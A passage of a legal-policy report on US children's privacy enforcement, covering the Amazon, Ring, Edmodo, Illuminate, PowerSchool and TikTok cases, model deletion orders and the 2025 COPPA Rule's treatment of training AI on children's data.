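Neither order explains why Amazon got milder terms than Ring. One possible reason is that Ring, according to the FTC, lacked valid consent from the start, so its training was unlawful when it happened. Many of Alexa's recordings were probably lawful to hold when Amazon first trained on them, and became unlawful only when it kept them too long. But this does not explain the mild treatment of the transcripts that Amazon kept after deletion requests. According to the government, Amazon trained on that data when it should no longer have had it, yet the order lets it keep the resulting models. Alexa also served many adults, and deleting its whole speech model because of the children's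 share of the data would have raised the proportionality problem that Wilf-Townsend describes.

A company that breaks the rules can also use a model for its whole commercial life before a regulator orders its deletion. The Ring order of June 2023 concerned videos more than five years old, and Ring may have replaced most of the models built from them by then. Still, Ring had to look for surviving models and swear that it had deleted them. Amazon paid $25 million but could keep everything it had gained from past training on children's voices.

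### What an auditor would need to check

Checking a ban on future use requires records that few outsiders see. An auditor would first need a list of every deletion, with the date Amazon processed it, and a map of every place where copies might remain. Those places include files that annotators had worked on, as well as back-ups and separate databases, which FTC staff warned other companies not to forget. The auditor would then need each training run's start date, the list of recordings it used, and any earlier model it started from. If a run started on 1 March 2025, its list should contain no recording that Amazon had deleted before that day.

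To make that comparison, Amazon would have to keep a random identifier for each deleted recording, but not the recording itself. The comparison fails if engineers strip identifiers from files before training. The order may permit them to do this with transcripts, because a transcript that Amazon can't reasonably link to a person falls outside the order's definition of voice information, and apparently outside its definition of a child's personal information. But an audio file of a child's voice counts as personal information even without a name attached.

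Testing the model itself would not help an auditor much. To infer whether a particular recording was in the training data, the auditor would need a copy of the recording, which Amazon was supposed to have erased. A positive result would also not show whether Amazon had used the recording before deletion, which is allowed, or after. Investigators posing as customers could not have seen the transcripts that Amazon kept until mid-2019, because the text no longer appeared on screen.

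The order provides some ways to check compliance. For ten years, Amazon must record deletion requests and its responses, and a vice president must certify compliance annually. The certificate need not mention a breach that Amazon has already corrected. The FTC can demand documents on 30 days' notice. However, the 20-year privacy programme covers only location data from the Alexa app, and no independent assessor reviews how Amazon handles voice recordings. Ring has an assessor, but only for its privacy and security programme, which is separate from its duty to delete models. Amazon must also keep "all records necessary to demonstrate material compliance", which should include lists of training data, though the order never mentions them.

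## Edmodo and classroom software: who may consent for pupils

Amazon had parents' consent to record their children. Makers of classroom software usually deal with a school instead, and one teacher can sign up a whole class in a few minutes. COPPA does not mention schools, but schools have approved software on parents' behalf for 25 years, relying on a passage in a 1999 FTC document.

### Where schools get their authority

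The explanatory statement that the FTC published with the original COPPA Rule lets a school act as the parents' agent and authorise the collection itself, or pass the company's notice to parents and gather their answers. Authorising collection directly is far less work, but the FTC requires the company to first tell the school what it collects, how it uses the information and to whom it discloses it. The company may then presume that the school has the parents' consent, as the FTC explains in its guidance, but only if it collects the information for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. FTC staff repeated that limit in 2020, when the pandemic moved lessons online, according to Law360's *Schools Can Give COPPA Consent For Kids Amid Pandemic*. COPPA binds the company, not the school, so the company is in breach if a school approves something it had no power to approve.

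Schools' authority to consent for pupils is less secure than its long use suggests. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, saw nothing in COPPA's text that limits parents' right to notice and consent while their children are at school. Ferguson added that, because COPPA overrides inconsistent state laws, companies might have to ask parents even where state law lets schools decide. Ferguson withheld a final view but has since become the FTC's chairman. In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorisation to the COPPA Rule, but it left this out of the 2025 amendments.

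Ferguson was commenting on a lawsuit against IXL Learning, whose educational software tens of millions of students use. Parents accused the company of collecting and selling their children's data without permission. IXL replied that the schools had accepted its terms as the parents' agents under COPPA, and so had bound the parents to private arbitration. The FTC (2024) filed a brief disputing this, and in November 2024 a federal judge in California rejected IXL's argument in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc*. The judge noted that the 1999 statement says only that the Rule "does not preclude" schools from acting as agents, which does not make them agents. Even if COPPA had made them agents, the judge held, agreeing to arbitration would have gone beyond their authority.

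The parents' victory was partial. According to Goldman's *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed the judge on a separate point in April 2026 and sent the case back. The judge must now examine whether parents accepted the terms themselves by letting their children keep using the software after learning of those terms. A company could try the same argument to defend training on pupils' work, but COPPA requires verifiable consent in advance, and a parent's failure to object would not meet that standard.

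### What Edmodo did with its permission

Edmodo, a Californian company owned by NetDragon of Hong Kong, ran virtual classrooms where teachers set assignments, gave quizzes and exchanged messages with pupils. On 22 May 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice sued it on the FTC's behalf. Any teacher could open a free account without a contract or the school's approval, then invite pupils. These pupils supplied their names and email addresses and, at various times, their phone numbers or birth dates. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. A paid version, Edmodo Enterprise, involved a contract with the school or district.

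The department argued that Edmodo had no valid permission whichever role the schools were playing. It said schools could not have acted as the parents' agents because Edmodo never gave them proper notice. The free sign-up screen only linked to the terms of service and privacy policy, which teachers did not have to open, and the Enterprise contracts did not give proper notice either. On the free version, Edmodo also used children's device identifiers and IP addresses to show contextual advertisements, which companies usually match to the page rather than to a profile of the reader. The department still considered this a commercial use that only a parent could approve. If a school cannot authorise that, it is hard to see how it could authorise a company to train a model for sale to other customers.

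The schools could not have served as go-betweens either, because they had hardly been told that this was their job. A paragraph at the bottom of the second page of Edmodo's terms made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. It offered a sample permission slip and further information, but linked to neither. Edmodo did not check whether any parent had agreed, and some schools wrongly told parents that the platform carried no advertisements. The government also charged Edmodo with an unfair practice for pushing its legal duties onto teachers. According to the FTC (2023), this was the first time it had made such a claim about a company's dealings with schools.

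Edmodo also had no deletion policy before March 2020. By then it held about 36 million pupil accounts, of which one million were active. It then began deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, but the department thought Edmodo had not justified that period either.

Tracking of this kind was common in education software. In May 2022, Human Rights Watch published *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?*, which examined more than 160 education products that 49 governments had recommended during the pandemic. Its researchers searched the apps' code for tracking components, recorded the data that apps and websites sent out as they ran, and compared the results with the products' privacy policies. They concluded that 89% of the products had data practices that put children's rights at risk or infringed them. Many sent data to advertising technology companies, generally without the knowledge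 of children or parents. The 89% includes products that could track children but that the researchers did not observe doing so, and the testing dates from 2021, so the figure does not measure the practices of classroom software today. In 2023, Human Rights Watch found that education websites in Brazil, including two built by state education authorities, were sending children's data to outside companies.

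### What the Edmodo order required

Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court entered the order in late June 2023. The penalty was $6 million, or $10 for each American under 13 who used the platform in 2020, but the order suspended payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Permanent Injunction Imposed On Online Education Platform Company Edmodo, LLC* attributes this to the company's inability to pay. The $6 million falls due if the sworn financial statement that Edmodo gave the FTC turns out to be materially false. Failing to delete a model would not make the penalty due, although a court could punish that failure in other ways.

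The order bars Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens. Edmodo may rely on a school's authorisation only under a written agreement that limits the data to educational purposes, lists all the personal information collected and explains how Edmodo will use and disclose it. A named school employee must confirm that they have the authority to sign, and the school must be able to review the data, stop its use and have it deleted. The terms bind only Edmodo, but they would be a reasonable model for another company that wants to train on pupils' work, provided the agreement lists training as a use.

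Within 60 days Edmodo had to destroy the personal information from every account without valid consent or authorisation. Within 90 days it had to delete any Affected Work Product and confirm this under penalty of perjury. The U.S. Department of Justice and Edmodo adopted the Kurbo definition of that term but limited it to information that the company had collected without verifiable parental consent or school authorisation. Edmodo could therefore keep a model built entirely on properly authorised data. The limit made little difference to Edmodo because, on the government's account, no school had received proper notice, so almost any model built on its American pupils' data would have to be deleted. As with Kurbo, the complaint did not mention any models or algorithms.

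### Ordering a company that has closed to delete its models

Edmodo had left the American market by the time of the lawsuit. In August 2022 it announced that Edmodo.com would close the following month, and THE Journal's *Edmodo Users* (2022) reported its promise to delete the data of all 100 million users worldwide so that even Edmodo could not recover it. If the company kept its word, the order's data deletion clause applied to almost no data eight months later. But the announcement did not mention models, so the model clause covered something Edmodo had not already offered to give up.

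The deletion clause could also have had some practical effect, because Edmodo had not gone out of business. NetDragon's *Edmodo Announced Closure of Its B2C Version* (2022) presented the closure as a way to concentrate on selling the platform to governments, with Egypt, Thailand and Ghana among the prospects. The order excludes services for foreign governments, so it does not cover a model built on data that an Egyptian government service collected. But the deletion clause depends on where the training data came from, not where the model runs. If Edmodo had trained a model on American children's quiz results and installed it in the Egyptian service, it would have had to delete the model. The order also binds Edmodo's successors, so a buyer of the company could not have brought the model back.

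I think the main use of a model deletion order against a company that has shut down is to prevent the model from being moved or sold. The order is a very weak punishment, because a company with no customers loses nothing by deleting a model it no longer runs. Any deterrent effect of the Edmodo clause was on other companies, which the FTC warned by citing the case in its guidance.

Closure also makes compliance harder to check, because a company that has deleted its accounts can no longer compare a model's training data with the accounts that lacked authorisation. A regulator would need a list of the company's models and their training data before deletion begins. The Edmodo order did not require one.

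### Illuminate and PowerSchool

The education cases since Edmodo have mostly concerned security. Illuminate Education sells software that tracks attendance, grades and academic progress. In a breach it discovered in January 2022, a hacker accessed the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health information. According to the FTC, a supplier had warned the company of its security weaknesses almost two years earlier.

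California, Connecticut and New York settled with Illuminate for $5.1 million in November 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *Edtech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) notes that this was the first enforcement action under the student privacy laws of California and Connecticut. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement* reports that the company must also secure its backup databases and remind school districts to review the pupil data it stores for them.

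The FTC announced its own settlement with Illuminate a few weeks later and made it final on 5 June 2026. Illuminate paid the agency nothing because, like Everalbum, it was charged only under the FTC Act, which allows no penalty for a first breach. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Illuminate to delete, within 90 days, any personal information that it does not need for its contracts and its customers have not asked it to keep. The company must also publish a retention schedule and pay for independent security assessments for ten years.

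The final order is stricter than the draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had objected that the draft let Illuminate keep data "in connection with" its products, which could cover almost any secondary use. The final order requires the information to be "reasonably necessary to provide products or services" under contracts with customers. EPIC welcomed the change in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). The new wording makes AI training harder to justify, because a company can connect training with a product much more easily than it can show that a school's service needs it. However, Illuminate does not have to delete data that can no longer reasonably be linked to a person, so it could probably de-identify its records and train on them.

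The order has no model deletion clause, for a sensible reason. Illuminate had obtained the data lawfully, under contract with schools, and the FTC complained that the company guarded it badly. Poor security does not mean that a model built on those records used unlawfully collected data.

PowerSchool, a much larger supplier of school software, faces lawsuits over a data breach and its own use of data. The 2024 breach exposed information about nearly 50 million students and teachers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). In March 2026, a federal judge in California let many of the resulting claims proceed. The Texas Attorney General has also sued, alleging that PowerSchool misled customers about its security. These cases have not yet produced an order specifying what PowerSchool must do.

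A separate case, *Cherkin v. PowerSchool*, is closer to the question of AI training because the plaintiffs object to the company using pupils' data for its own commercial benefit. In March 2025, Judge James Donato dismissed some claims but let the invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment claims continue. ParentMap quotes the judge as saying that the data came from pupils' "legally required education". The unjust enrichment claim is more interesting here because it seeks the company's gain, not only compensation for harm.

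In February 2026, PowerSchool and its co-defendants agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle claims that they had secretly recorded students' communications on Naviance, a platform for planning college and careers. *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action Over Alleged Interception* (2026) lists the Board of Education of the City of Chicago among those settling, so a school authority that parents are supposed to trust with their consent was a defendant alongside its supplier. By contrast, a federal judge dismissed the claims against Instructure, another education technology company, in August 2025, in what The Recorder (2025) described as apparently the first complete dismissal in this group of cases.

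None of these orders and settlements, including those from 2026, dealt with AI trained on pupils' work, and no American regulator appears to have brought a case over this. The Edmodo clause remains the closest model for such a case.

### Essays from 200 schools

Suppose a tutoring company fine-tunes another developer's language model to mark essays, meaning that it trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset is 40,000 essays by children under 13, 200 from each of 200 schools. The agreements with 170 schools cover training. The other 30 cover only feedback to the pupil, so the company trains on 6,000 essays, or 15% of the total, without permission.

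If the company always meant to train on the essays and left this out of its notice to the 30 schools, those schools never gave valid authorisation. Under the Edmodo wording, the company would have to destroy the 6,000 essays unless the schools properly agreed within 60 days. It would also have to delete the whole fine-tuned model, even though the other 34,000 essays were authorised, as under the Kurbo order. Late agreement from the schools would not change this, because the definition depends on whether the company had authorisation when it collected the essays.

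That emphasis on collection leaves a gap. Suppose the company collected the essays for feedback, with proper notice, and decided a year later to train on them. It would have breached the order's requirement to get fresh consent for a material change, but it could argue that it had authorisation when it collected the essays, so the model was not Affected Work Product. The FTC would have to rely on another clause, which bars the company from "using, or benefitting from" children's data collected before the order without valid permission. Running a model trained on the essays looks like benefiting from them. Still, a regulator drafting an order for AI training would do better to cover information "collected or used" without authorisation.

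The 170 signed agreements might not protect the company either. The Edmodo order's definition of an educational purpose excludes commercial purposes unrelated to the service the school requested. Marking essays for the same schools probably counts as educational. But if the company licensed the model to a publisher, the FTC could treat the training as it treated Edmodo's advertisements, as a use that no school could have authorised.

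The company's best defences concern the data. The Edmodo order does not cover essays by pupils aged 13 or over. If the company removed names and account numbers before training, it could also argue that it had not used personal information to develop the model. However, the Edmodo order, unlike Illuminate's, has no express exception for such data, and the essays may still contain personal information because children often write about their families.

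Even if all of these defences failed, the company could fine-tune the original model again on the 34,000 authorised essays, for a small fraction of what the original cost to train. The order would not cover the original model, because the other developer built it without the essays. If it had been trained on the essays, the same clause would require deleting it too.

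## TikTok, 2019 to 2026: fines and court supervision

TikTok, ByteDance's short-video app, has settled two children's privacy cases with the federal government, while Kurbo, Amazon and Edmodo have each settled one. The government says TikTok was already under a court order when it broke the law the second time. TikTok's record is therefore the best available test of whether fines and supervision change how a large company handles children's data.

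### The Musical.ly order

TikTok's first case concerned Musical.ly, a music video app that ByteDance, a Chinese company, bought in December 2017 and merged into TikTok in August 2018. The Justice Department sued Musical.ly in February 2019 after the FTC referred the case, and Judge Otis Wright of the federal court in Los Angeles signed an agreed order a month later.

PPC Land (2026), a news site for advertisers, summarises the allegations. Until October 2016, the app had a tab listing other users within 50 miles, whom anyone could follow or message. It began asking new users their age only in July 2017, three years after its launch. Thousands of parents complained that their children had opened accounts without their knowledge. The government accused the company of collecting children's data without notice or parental consent, ignoring deletion requests and keeping the data too long.

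Musical.ly's penalty was $5.7 million, almost twice the previous COPPA record. The company also had to take down every video made by a user under 13, and either destroy the data it had improperly collected or get parents' consent for it, according to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026). Published accounts of the order don't mention models. The order came eight months before the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms, so Musical.ly could apparently keep any recommendation models it had trained on children's viewing.

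The rest of the order set up long-term supervision. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* (2026) goes through it section by section, using the proposed text that the FTC publishes. The ban on breaking the COPPA Rule has no end date. The company had to file one sworn compliance report after a year, and for ten years tell the FTC about certain corporate changes. For the same ten years it had to create records that demonstrate compliance, including copies of complaints and of every screen on which it collected children's information. The government could demand documents and take sworn testimony on 14 days' notice. (The Justice Department has since described the order as requiring sworn reports for ten years, and the signed text may differ from the proposal.)

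Neither description includes an independent auditor, so this kind of supervision relies on the company to report on itself. But it strengthens the government's position if the company breaks the order, because the government can ask the court that issued it to hold the company in contempt instead of filing a new lawsuit.

### What the government says TikTok did under the order

On 2 August 2024, the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance. According to the FTC, TikTok began violating the 2019 order shortly after it took effect.

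Several allegations concern data that TikTok knew it should not have. As of 2020, its policy was to keep the account of a child it knew was under 13 unless the child had explicitly admitted their age and the account met other rigid conditions. Human reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. TikTok continued to collect data from the accounts it kept, including data that let it target advertising at them. It also let people sign up through Google or Instagram without giving an age. It labelled these accounts "age unknown", and there were eventually millions of them.

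The government said that TikTok's separate Kids Mode collected more information than the service needed, and that TikTok used this information to build profiles of children. TikTok shared some of it with Facebook and AppsFlyer, an advertising analytics company, to win back children who had been using Kids Mode less.

Parents had to go through several steps to have a child's account deleted, and TikTok often failed to act on their requests. Sometimes it made them fill in a second form that repeated the first. An executive responsible for child safety told the then chief executive that "we already have all the info that's needed" to delete a child's data. The executive added that if the parent did not return the second form, TikTok would have actual knowledge of an underage user and would have done nothing. Actual knowledge triggers COPPA's duties, so the second form did not protect TikTok,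 and the message suggests that people inside the company understood this.

The lawsuit sought a new injunction and civil penalties, which could then reach $51,744 per violation per day. The FTC's account of the lawsuit does not include a request that TikTok delete models, a remedy the agency had already obtained from Kurbo, Edmodo and Ring. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

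### The August 2026 settlement

The Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement on 21 August 2026 under which TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court ended the 2019 order. Axios' *Scoop* reported that TikTok did not admit wrongdoing.

The announcement does not mention deleting data or models. Sasipornkarn (2026), in *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*, notes that the department specified no action beyond the payment. The campaign group Fairplay said in its *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) that TikTok had taken on "no new obligations". The settlement could include a confidential deletion term, but the department described the deal's benefits at some length and would have had good reason to mention one, so the settlement appears not to require deletion. The 2019 order's duty to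 destroy data or obtain consent remains, but it covered data that Musical.ly had collected.

ComplexDiscovery compares this with the December 2022 settlement between the FTC and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Epic paid a $275 million civil penalty over children's privacy. It also had to delete data it had collected from under-13s without parental consent, turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, set up a privacy programme and submit to regular independent audits. TikTok agreed to pay more but did not take on comparable duties.

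The department's reason was that TikTok had already changed. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. In response, investors including Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX formed an American joint venture in January 2026, in which ByteDance kept 19.9%. The department told the court that this new company was a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed" and that an order about the old owners' conduct should no longer bind it.

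PPC Land points out that this argument is odd, because the law holds successors responsible precisely so that companies cannot escape their obligations by reorganising. If a change of owner ended such an order, a company like Edmodo could lift the ban on a model by selling it.

The department also relied on a sworn statement by a TikTok employee, Camerin Hunt. Hunt stated that every new user must now enter a date of birth, and that in 2023 and 2024 TikTok asked everyone whose birth date it lacked to provide one and banned those who did not answer or gave an age under 13. Software scans captions, biographies and direct messages for signs that a user is underage, and two levels of human reviewers check the accounts it flags. TikTok says it bans tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts and deletes their data. The statement contains no estimate of how many children remain on the platform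 or how often the reviewers are wrong.

### What the judge refused

The parties filed the request to end the order in the 2024 case, although it carried the number of the 2019 case, and George Wu, the judge in the 2024 case, handled it. On 18 September he tentatively ruled against it. His main reason, quoted in Shepardson (2026), *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, was that without further details of the settlement, the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy", or that ending the order was a suitable response to the changes the government described. According to Constantin, he also found that neither side had shown the order's obligations to be obsolete.

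The government had made its request harder to grant by calling the payment substantial in its motion without stating the amount. The $400 million figure came only from the press announcement. The government had argued that a judge should approve an unopposed request to end an order unless doing so would be unfair, inadequate or unreasonable. As a fallback, it argued that it met a stricter test, which requires an unforeseen change of circumstances that makes the order harmful to the public interest, and a remedy suited to that change. Wu's wording is close to the stricter test.

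At the 21 September hearing, Wu said the Justice Department had given him no information about why he should end the order, and that he would not end it just because the department had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

Press reports disagree about how much he rejected. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) begins by reporting that Wu rejected the $400 million settlement. Shepardson, writing before the hearing, reported that he was inclined to reject only the part that would end the order. The narrower account is almost certainly right. The motion that Wu had to decide asked him to end the 2019 order. The government had announced the $300 million as payable immediately, whatever happened to the order, and PPC Land had explained before the hearing that if the judge refused, the government would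 keep that sum and the order would continue. The confusion may come from earlier coverage, such as Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026), which reported that the settlement as a whole needed court approval. (Meta's much larger settlement with the states did go to a judge as a consent judgment, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) acknowledges that approving one is at the court's discretion.)

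There seem to have been no public reports of an appeal, a new motion or a further ruling by early December 2026. If none has occurred, TikTok owes $300 million but not the remaining $100 million, and it stays under the 2019 order, whose reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029. The government could return to court with the details Wu wanted.

TikTok also faces a class action by families, which the federal settlement does not appear to cover. In November 2025 Wu let most of the families' claims proceed, including unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025). The *Amended Consolidated Complaint* (Cohen Milstein, 2025) accuses TikTok of building profiles of under-13s to target advertising and of collecting their data in Kids Mode. An unjust enrichment claim could recover some of what TikTok gained from that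 data, which the government's settlement does not measure.

### Fines on other platforms and in Europe

Regulators elsewhere have imposed fines of a similar size for different conduct.

| Company | Authority and year | Amount | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly | United States, 2019 | $5.7 million | Collecting under-13s' data without parental consent |
| YouTube | United States and New York, 2019 | $170 million | Tracking viewers of children's channels for advertising without parental consent |
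| Instagram | Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | Exposing teenagers' contact details and making their accounts public by default |
| Epic Games | United States, 2022 | $275 million | Collecting under-13s' data without parental consent |
| TikTok | United Kingdom, 2023 | £12.7 million | Letting under-13s use the app without parental consent |
| TikTok | Ireland, 2023 | €345 million | Making teenagers' accounts public by default |
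| TikTok | United States, 2026 | $300 million, plus $100 million if a court ends the 2019 order | Collecting and keeping under-13s' data, and breaking the 2019 order |

Ireland handles many of the EU's largest cases because Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters there. Both Irish fines in the table mainly concern users aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not cover. The Irish authority also gave TikTok three months to bring its practices into compliance, but none of the European decisions in the table required a company to delete a model.

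An announced fine may not be final for years. TikTok appealed the British fine, and in July 2025 a tribunal rejected its preliminary argument that the UK regulator had no power to impose it, but left the rest of the appeal undecided. Meta and TikTok also challenged their Irish fines in court, and neither case seems to have reached a final judgment. The American settlements avoid this delay because the company agrees to pay, but they leave the allegations unproven.

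### Do the fines deter?

A fine deters a company from breaking the law if it exceeds what the company expects to gain, after allowing for the chance of not being caught. The gain from children's data is not public, so critics compare fines with total revenue. Fairplay puts TikTok's annual revenue at $33 billion. On that figure, $300 million is a little over three days' revenue and $400 million is between four and five. The YouTube penalty was about nine hours of 2019 revenue for its parent company, Alphabet.

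Comparing the penalty with total revenue exaggerates the problem, because TikTok earned most of that revenue lawfully from adults and teenagers. If under-13s brought in 1% of $33 billion, that would be $330 million in a single year, more than TikTok must pay for conduct that allegedly lasted about five years. TikTok's revenue was lower in the earlier years and some of the money would have covered costs, but TikTok also had a good chance of never paying a penalty.

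Fairplay's *Statement on DOJ's Reported Settlement with TikTok* (2026) compares the $400 million settlement with the maximum penalty of about $53,000 per violation. At that rate, $400 million covers fewer than 8,000 violations, while the government alleged that TikTok had let millions of children onto the platform. But the statutory maximum is a poor yardstick because settlements fall far below it. The settlement was not small compared with what other companies paid per child. At Kurbo's rate of about $81 per child, $400 million would cover 4.9 million children. The British fine came to about £9 for each of the 1.4 million under-13s whom the regulator estimated were using TikTok.

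TikTok's conduct after 2019 is better evidence than any of these ratios. It paid a record $5.7 million penalty and came under a court order, with a sworn compliance report due around March 2020. The government says that in the same year TikTok had a policy of keeping accounts it knew belonged to children. TikTok closed the "age unknown" gap only with the campaign of 2023 and 2024. By then it also faced the British and Irish fines and, in 2024, the threat of a ban in the United States, so nobody can say which of these prompted the change. But it seems clear that the penalty and the duty to report were not enough by themselves.

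Court supervision may still have had some value. TikTok agreed to pay an extra $100 million if the government got the order lifted, when about two and a half years of routine reporting remained under it. ComplexDiscovery notes that the parties never explained how they arrived at the split, so the $100 million may not be the price of the order. If it is even roughly the price, TikTok valued its release at more than seventeen times the original penalty. Routine reporting can't cost that much, but the open-ended ban and the risk of contempt probably can. The government made little use of either, though. According to the FTC's account, it responded to the alleged breaches with a new lawsuit, five years after the order.

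Other people who worked on the case thought the deal was weak. MLex (2026) quotes Douglas Farrar, a former FTC spokesman, who called TikTok's violations "by far the worst of any investigation we did" and the payment a fraction of a real fine. Farrar served under the administration that brought the lawsuit and was criticising the one that settled it.

### Why a recommendation system is a special case

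TikTok's main product is a model that predicts what each viewer will watch. Companies train recommendation systems like this on people's behaviour, such as how long they watched and what they skipped, and keep training them as new behaviour comes in. A recommendation system can therefore change every day, unlike the speech model in the Alexa example, which stayed the same until engineers replaced it. These changes make it hard to say what an order to delete the system would cover.

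Suppose the system stores one number, the seconds that viewers are likely to spend on a slime video. Every night the company adds nine-tenths of the old number to one-tenth of that day's average. The number is 10, and adults watch for 10 seconds on average. One day a crowd of under-13s raises the average to 30, so the number becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. The company bans the children that night and deletes their records. With only adults watching, the number falls to 11.8 the next day and 11.62 the day after. After 30 days the children's effect has shrunk from 2 seconds to less than a tenth of a second, and after a year it is far too small to matter, though it never reaches exactly zero.

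In real systems, the children's effect can fade much more slowly because predictions affect what people watch. When the prediction is 12 seconds instead of 10, the system shows more slime videos, and some adults get into the habit of watching them. If half of the children's remaining effect shows up in the adults' average each day, about 0.43 seconds is left after 30 days, five times as much as without this feedback. These systems also store separate numbers for individual accounts, videos and sounds. When people stop watching a video, no new behaviour updates its numbers, so they can stay as the children left them. Engineers may also restart training from an older saved version or train a new version on old logs.

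The influence of old data on a model usually fades, but a company that relies on this is only predicting that it has happened in its own system. To demonstrate it, the company would have to train a comparison model without the children's data and show that the two models now behave alike. That would require the old logs, sorted by users' age, which the company should have deleted, as Amazon should have deleted its old recordings. An outsider would have even less evidence.

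An order like Kurbo's would suit TikTok's recommendation system poorly. Because the current version was built on every earlier one, TikTok would have to delete it however little the 2020 data still affected it, and the version that benefited most from that data would have been replaced long ago. A more useful order would make TikTok retrain from random weights, using only recent logs from accounts it had good reason to think lawful. That might be bearable, since recommendations depend heavily on recent behaviour. TikTok's American joint venture could have done this when it took over, but if it adopted ByteDance's weights instead, the change of owner did not remove the influence of the children's data.

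A single deletion would do little good if children could still get past the age checks with false birth dates and the system trained on their viewing. So continuing supervision matters more than a single deletion for a model that never stops training. The 2019 order could support some of that supervision, because it requires records that demonstrate compliance. But the records it lists are complaints and sign-up screens, and an inspector would also need a list of the accounts whose behaviour went into each day's training.

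## The 2025 US children's privacy rule and AI developers

The FTC finished its first revision of the COPPA Rule since 2013 while the government's second case against TikTok was pending. The review began in July 2019 and drew more than 175,000 comments in its first round. The FTC published the new text and its explanation of the changes in the Federal Register on 22 April 2025 as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

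The text of the 2025 rule doesn't mention AI, but the FTC's published explanation of it does. Together they make it much harder for a company to give children's data to an outside AI developer than to train its own AI on that data.

### Giving children's data to an AI developer

The old Rule already let parents agree to a company collecting and using their child's data without letting it share the data with third parties. Under the new Rule, the company must get separate verifiable consent from the parent to disclose the data, unless the disclosure is "integral to the website or online service". The FTC counts a disclosure as integral if the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. Disclosures for money, for advertising or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

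The company can ask for both consents during sign-up, or ask about disclosure later, when the child reaches a feature that involves it. The parent must take a distinct action to agree to the disclosure, and the company must tell parents who will receive the data and why. It also can't turn the child away because the parent refuses to allow disclosure. The FTC removed a sentence saying this from its draft, but only because it considered the ban already in place since 1999.

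Suppose a toy company sells a talking doll whose answers come from another company's language model. If the model's developer uses the child's words only to produce the doll's replies, the toy company doesn't need separate parental consent to share them, because the doll can't reply without sending them. If the developer also keeps the conversations to train its next model, the toy company must get separate parental consent for that use. In both cases, the toy company must first get written assurance from the developer that it will keep the conversations secure.

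The FTC's explanation is not part of the regulation, so a court could in principle find that AI training is sometimes integral to a service. But it would be hard to argue that a talking doll can't work unless children's conversations with it are used to train another company's future model.

### Training on data the company collected itself

The separate consent rule covers only disclosure. If the toy company trains its own model on the conversations, it can ask parents for a single consent to both the doll and the training.

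The FTC's January 2024 draft seemed stricter because it would have let companies keep children's data only for the specific purposes they collected it for, "and not for a secondary purpose". Mental Health America, a charity, expected this to stop platforms from using children's data to refine features that harm their mental health. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving a product was a secondary purpose. The FTC replied that "secondary purpose" had meant only purposes a company does not disclose. A company may collect children's data to improve its service, or for any other purpose, if its online notice gives the purpose, the business need for keeping the data and a time for deleting it. The FTC then deleted the phrase because it had confused people.

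The agency also rejected a proposal from EPIC to let companies keep data only as long as necessary and proportionate "to provide the service requested by a child or parent". That wording would have closed most of the gap, because a company rarely needs to train a future model to answer a child's question.

So a storytelling app for under-13s that wants to train its own speech model on its users' recordings must do the following:

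1. Tell parents directly, before recording their children, that it will use the recordings to train a model.
2. Obtain verifiable parental consent to that use.
3. Publish a retention policy that explains why it needs the recordings and when it will delete them.
4. Protect the recordings under a written security programme and reassess the risks at least once a year.
5. Delete the recordings when the stated period ends, or earlier if a parent asks.

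For recordings it has already collected under a notice that mentioned only storytelling, it needs fresh consent.

A company that doesn't disclose children's data can also use a weaker consent check, in which it emails or texts a parent and sends a confirmation message after the parent agrees. The FTC acknowledges that children can impersonate their parents more easily this way than with other approved methods, so it doesn't allow companies that disclose children's data to use it.

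A parent who likes the app but objects to the training has little leverage, since the company may close the child's account if the parent refuses. Another section of the Rule bars a company from making a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires, even with the parent's consent. This would stop the app from making children read word lists aloud before hearing a story just to gather training data, but it probably wouldn't stop the app from training on recordings it needed for the story anyway.

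The Rule has little effect on the model once it is trained. As under the Alexa order, the app's operator can delete the recordings and keep using the model, unless the recordings can still be retrieved from its weights.

The company can even sell the model. The Rule defines disclosure as releasing personal information in identifiable form, so licensing a model that reveals nothing about any child is apparently not a disclosure. If the app has 100,000 users and a tenth of their parents consent to sharing recordings with an outside developer, the company could give the developer recordings of only those 10,000 children but license it a model trained on recordings of all 100,000.

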